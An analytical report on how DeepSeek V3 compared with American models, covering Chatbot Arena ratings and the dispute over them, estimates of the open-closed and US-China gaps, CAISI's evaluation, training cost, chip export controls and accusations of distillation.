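On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, similar to the ratings of chess players. If two models' scores differ by *d* points, the higher-rated one should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their contests.

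Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reproduces the standings from around March 8, before DeepSeek updated V3. The December model was 13th with 1318 points, plus or minus about seven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 1309 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had 1269. The version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT at the end of January 2025 had 1377. By the formula, users would prefer that version to V3 about 58% of the time and would be almost evenly split between V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first 20 or so places include neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor any of the GPT-4o versions in DeepSeek's report, so V3 apparently ranked above all of them.

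Arena votes come from real users with their own questions, which nobody can put in the training data in advance. But voters often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and an agreeable style or neat layout can sway them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than V3 on the Stanford average but nine points lower on the Arena.

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, accused the Arena of favoring large companies. The researchers examined two million contests and found that some developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Models from Google and OpenAI had also appeared in so many contests that each company received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.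 The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage fades as new votes come in. It also objected that Singh and colleagues had put the share of open models at 8.8% when the real figure was 40.9%. That disagreement is mostly about labels, because Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, and the two groups add up to 38.6%.

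Willison was disappointed with LMArena's first reply because it did not address companies hiding their weaker results. In its longer reply, LMArena at least gave a figure for the effect, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

The dispute changes little for V3. The critics named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main beneficiaries, so any bias probably lowered V3's rank relative to OpenAI's and Google's models. V3 trailed the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o by 59 points, and an 11-point correction would not close that gap.

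In one of the critics' experiments, Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard is judged by a model, and DeepSeek's own table shows V3 nearly tied with Claude on it. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek trained V3 on Arena data, but a developer that did could greatly raise its Arena-Hard score without building a better model.

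### Where the results agree and where they conflict

Most outside evidence puts V3 ahead of the GPT-4o versions that DeepSeek tested. V3 did better in mathematics and on METR's science questions, ranked higher with users, and could complete tasks about twice as long as those GPT-4o could complete. Those tasks were mostly private, so memorization is unlikely to explain the lead. GPT-4o led by small margins on RE-Bench and Stanford's run of MMLU-Pro.

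V3 matched or beat the October Claude on public benchmarks made up of single questions, and users liked its answers at least as well. Claude was better at long tasks and much better on SimpleBench. Although V3 looks strongest where the questions are public, it also kept up with Claude on GPQA's held-out questions and on ForecastBench, where it could not have memorized the answers. Contamination is therefore a less likely explanation for these results than V3's later training, which DeepSeek had concentrated on mathematics and short programming problems with checkable answers, with little preparation for work that takes many steps. SimpleBench fits that explanation less well, but it is only one test. In January 2025, buyers had reason to pay more for Claude if they wanted an agent to fix software, but little reason if they wanted a model to answer questions.

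## What the result meant for the open–closed and US–China gaps

In November 2024, a month before V3 came out, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Its main example, as TIME reported, was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. If V3 had caught up with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single release had closed much of that gap.

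The one-year figure was less reliable than it looked. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, recalculated old lags on a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built for comparing models across years. He put Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind, which is exactly the time between GPT-4o's launch and Llama's. Epoch AI's own later index also has the two almost level, at 128.1 for Llama and 128.4 for the May GPT-4o. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126 on that index, so closed models took 14 months to gain about two points. A small difference in Llama's score could therefore move its lag by a year.

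### How far behind V3 was

Estimates of V3's own lag range from three and a half months to almost ten. METR gave one for open-weight models in its report on V3, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Others come from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), for which Cloutier, Kan and colleagues tested old and new models for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), an online chart based on Artificial Analysis's main index.

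| Source | Closed model at about V3's level | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | o1-preview | 3.5 months | An index of many benchmarks |
| METR | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 6 months | Agent tasks, mostly private |
| Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-4o | 7.5 months | Four older public tests |
| Amodei | US models in general | 7–10 months | His own judgment |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 months | An index of recent, hard benchmarks |

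Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis published scores for V3 but not a lag, so those two figures are the time between the closed model's first release and V3's. On Epoch AI's index, V3 (132.3) scored above the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) and below o1-preview (134.6), which was released in September 2024.

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. Cloutier and colleagues used benchmarks from before reasoning models, such as school-level word problems and single-function programs. They set the best score on each to 100 and averaged the results, which gave GPT-4o 95.5 and V3 94.1. Tests this easy can't separate strong models well. The 9.8-month figure comes from benchmarks hard enough for the models of 2026. A chat model from 2024 gets little right on them, and the order of very weak models is noisy, according to the chart's notes. Claude 3 Opus scores 5.5 points below V3 on Epoch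 AI's index, so treating the two as equals seems too harsh on V3 overall, though it may be fair for long agent tasks, where V3 was weak.

METR's estimate of a six-month lag is one of the shorter ones, so V3 did not do especially badly on private questions. METR also said that open-weight models had previously lagged much further behind on its tasks, which is the best independent support for DeepSeek's claim that the gap was narrowing.

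Amodei counted from training dates, while METR counted from release dates. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay and that DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before it, which gives his gap of 7 to 10 months. By release date, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was six months older than V3. The two estimates are therefore closer than they appear, though Amodei also thought that Claude was still clearly the better model.

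All five figures compare V3 with an older model of similar ability, so they don't measure how far ahead the best closed model was when V3 came out. OpenAI had already begun to replace the kind of model DeepSeek had caught up with, and the December version of o1 was 8.2 points ahead of V3 on Epoch AI's index. The average gap between the best open and closed models has been about the same since, at 7 points in one Epoch AI analysis and 8 in a later one. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on the machine-learning test WeirdML, also found that o1-preview had far surpassed the earlier Claude models by September 2024.

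### The gap after V3

DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after V3. According to Raschka, R1 matched o1-preview 130 days after that model's release. Cloutier and colleagues used a different set of tests and found that R1 scored 12.1 points below o1-preview. By their measure, open models closed that gap only with the updated R1 of May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

Cloutier and colleagues see this as a repeating cycle in which a closed model introduces a new kind of ability, others work out how to copy it, and each round takes half as long as the one before. In the latest round, on agent work, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The pattern is based on three rounds and depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. Catching up with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests,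 took six months. Cloutier and colleagues also admit that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though the newer Kimi K3 beats it on their benchmarks.

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by three months on average. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, so its averages do not show such a halving.

Across 17 benchmarks compared in May 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both, the gap had been smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and had grown since. One likely reason for the longer lag on private tests is that developers train on tasks resembling the public ones, intentionally or not. Another, as with METR's tests of V3, is that the outside companies hosting Chinese models for private tests may run them in a degraded form.

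The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. It put the model eight months behind the American frontier, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied a gap of only about two months.

CAISI used a method from the design of school exams. It gives every model one number for ability, θ, and every task one number for difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

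1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models. On its scale, 200 points of ability triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance.

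A single number hides a very uneven record. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on three mathematics exams and a science test, and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond. It was 14 to 17 points behind on three others:

- a set of hacking challenges (32% to 46%);
- PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite programs in another language (44% to 60%);
- ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles (46% to 63%).

CAISI gave each of five fields equal weight, but hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each in this comparison, so two of V4 Pro's worst results strongly affect its overall score. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from only some of the challenges. Outsiders can't check PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps it private. The two-month figure has support beyond DeepSeek's own claim, since *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's scores to estimate that V4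 Pro is 2.2 months behind.

Politics is another reason for caution. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, and when it published an earlier evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That evaluation covered R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1, but not the V3 of December 2024, so its findings about weak security and political bias are not about that model.

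In CAISI's favor, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that the model was running properly. A gap of eight months is probably a fair estimate for unfamiliar problems and long tasks, and two months for exam questions. V3 had also done better against Claude on exam questions than on the other tasks.

The cybersecurity gap falls in between. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October, Barry measured a gap of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

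The most recent figures, Raschka's from December 3, 2026, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and neither model changed in between. A lag measured to the present grows by a day every day until the next open release, so published figures differ partly because they were calculated on different dates. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. The Interconnects newsletter article *What comes next with open models* gives a much wider range, with open models always 6 to 18 months behind.

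### Two gaps that became one

Before V3, the open–closed gap was largely between American companies, with Meta's Llama on one side and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the other. V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B, and from then on the strongest open-weight models were usually Chinese, while the strongest closed ones were American. The gap between the best open and closed models was therefore usually also a gap between China and the United States.

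Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* shows the two gaps merging in Chatbot Arena scores. In January 2024 the best closed model led the best open one by 8.0%, and the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3%. By February 2025 both leads were the same, 1.7%, because R1 was now both the best open model and the best Chinese one. These are percentages of the Arena score. At scores of around 1,370, a 1.7% lead is about 23 points, which means users would prefer the leading model about 53% of the time.

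Later reports often treat the two gaps as one. A Tom's Hardware article about a Mozilla report, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, compares Chinese open models with "frontier US offerings". When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) quoted analysts who thought it could bring China within weeks of the United States.

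The open–closed and US–China gaps are similar but not identical. Some Chinese models are closed, but counting them changes little. Alibaba's closed Qwen2.5-Max, from January 2025, scores 132.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 132.3 for V3. American companies still release open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo, the best of them in Raschka's comparison, was 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind Kimi. If an American open model overtook the Chinese ones, the two gaps would diverge again.

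### The dispute over cost and chips

V3's reported training cost of $5.576 million caused a longer argument than its scores. Amodei accepted the figure and denied that it was remarkable. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and he guessed that the cost of reaching a given level falls about fourfold a year. V3 came roughly a year after the training of the American models he had in mind. He also judged V3 to be weaker than they were, by about as much as halving the training budget would make a model. Multiplying the two gives

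4 × 2 = 8,

so a model like V3 could cost an eighth as much without any break in the trend.

Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Eight times V3's figure is about $45 million, so unless Claude cost more than that, V3 was on the trend or slightly short of it. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations for Claude and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3, a ratio of 7.9, which also suggests that V3 was close to the trend.

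Both of his factors are open to doubt. The fourfold figure is a guess. The published estimate he mentions, from his team's 2020 work, is a 1.68-fold gain a year from better algorithms alone, which would reduce the expected saving to 3.4-fold. The factor of two may hold for Claude, but V3 beat GPT-4o on most outside tests, so there should be no discount for that model.

Llama 3.1 405B is a better comparison in one respect, because Meta published how much compute it used to train the model. V3 came out five months later and scored four points higher on Epoch AI's index with about one eleventh of the training compute. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, five months would explain only a 1.8-fold reduction. DeepSeek was therefore far more efficient than Meta, even if it was not more efficient than Anthropic.

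Amodei had an interest in the answer. His company competes with DeepSeek, he had called for tighter controls on chip sales a few weeks earlier, and he declined to give Claude's exact cost. But his point that one training run is only part of an AI company's costs doesn't depend on Anthropic's private figures. He cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Bank of America similarly called the $5.58 million figure "misleading", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, although DeepSeek had stated what the figure left out.

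Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and both sides of the debate over those rules cited V3 as evidence. In *DeepSeek FAQ*, an article in his newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson (2025) argued that many of V3's innovations were ways around the slow connections between export-compliant H800 chips. On this reading, the controls had pushed DeepSeek to become more efficient, and the United States would do better to out-innovate its rivals than to deny them chips.

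Amodei replied to such arguments that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. He wrote that they had not failed, since Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. He thought that AI smarter than almost all people would need millions of chips, and that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth but not a hundred billion. He also argued that efficiency did not weaken the case for controls, because companies put every saving into training a better model.

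V3's design supports Thompson on some details, such as the four-server limit on each token's experts. But mixture-of-experts and 8-bit arithmetic save money on any chip, so DeepSeek would have had reason to use them even without the controls. V3 is also a poor test of Amodei's main claim, which concerned clusters hundreds of times larger than the 2,048-chip cluster used to train V3. The evidence since then is mixed. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. China has remained far behind in chips, whether because of the controls or something else, but its best models have stayed within months of the American ones.

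In January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's share price fell about 17% in a day. R1 set off the panic, but it was V3's cost figure that alarmed investors, and both V3 and the figure had been public for a month. Amodei called the fall "baffling" and thought V3 was the more important piece of engineering. He suspected that R1 drew more attention because, unlike OpenAI's o1, it let users read its chain of thought.

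### Distillation from American models

Some critics suspected that V3 owed its scores to the models it was competing with. The day after its release, Kyle Wiggers (2024) reported in TechCrunch, in *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT*, that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. This could happen if V3 was trained on ChatGPT's answers, but also if it was trained on the public web, which by 2024 contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT.

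In the R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, Guo and colleagues wrote that V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek had not deliberately added text generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. Outsiders can't verify this without the data. The statement also covers only pre-training, whereas distilling a chat model usually means fine-tuning another model on its answers. In its account of fine-tuning, DeepSeek names only its own models as sources. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled other companies' models, though he had strong reason to press the claim.

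More serious accusations followed, concerning later models. In September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that three US security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

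Moonshot says the gains in Kimi K3 came from its own architecture. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. This suggests that Chinese progress does not depend entirely on copying. It is weaker evidence that no copying took place, since Moonshot could have collected American models' answers before then.
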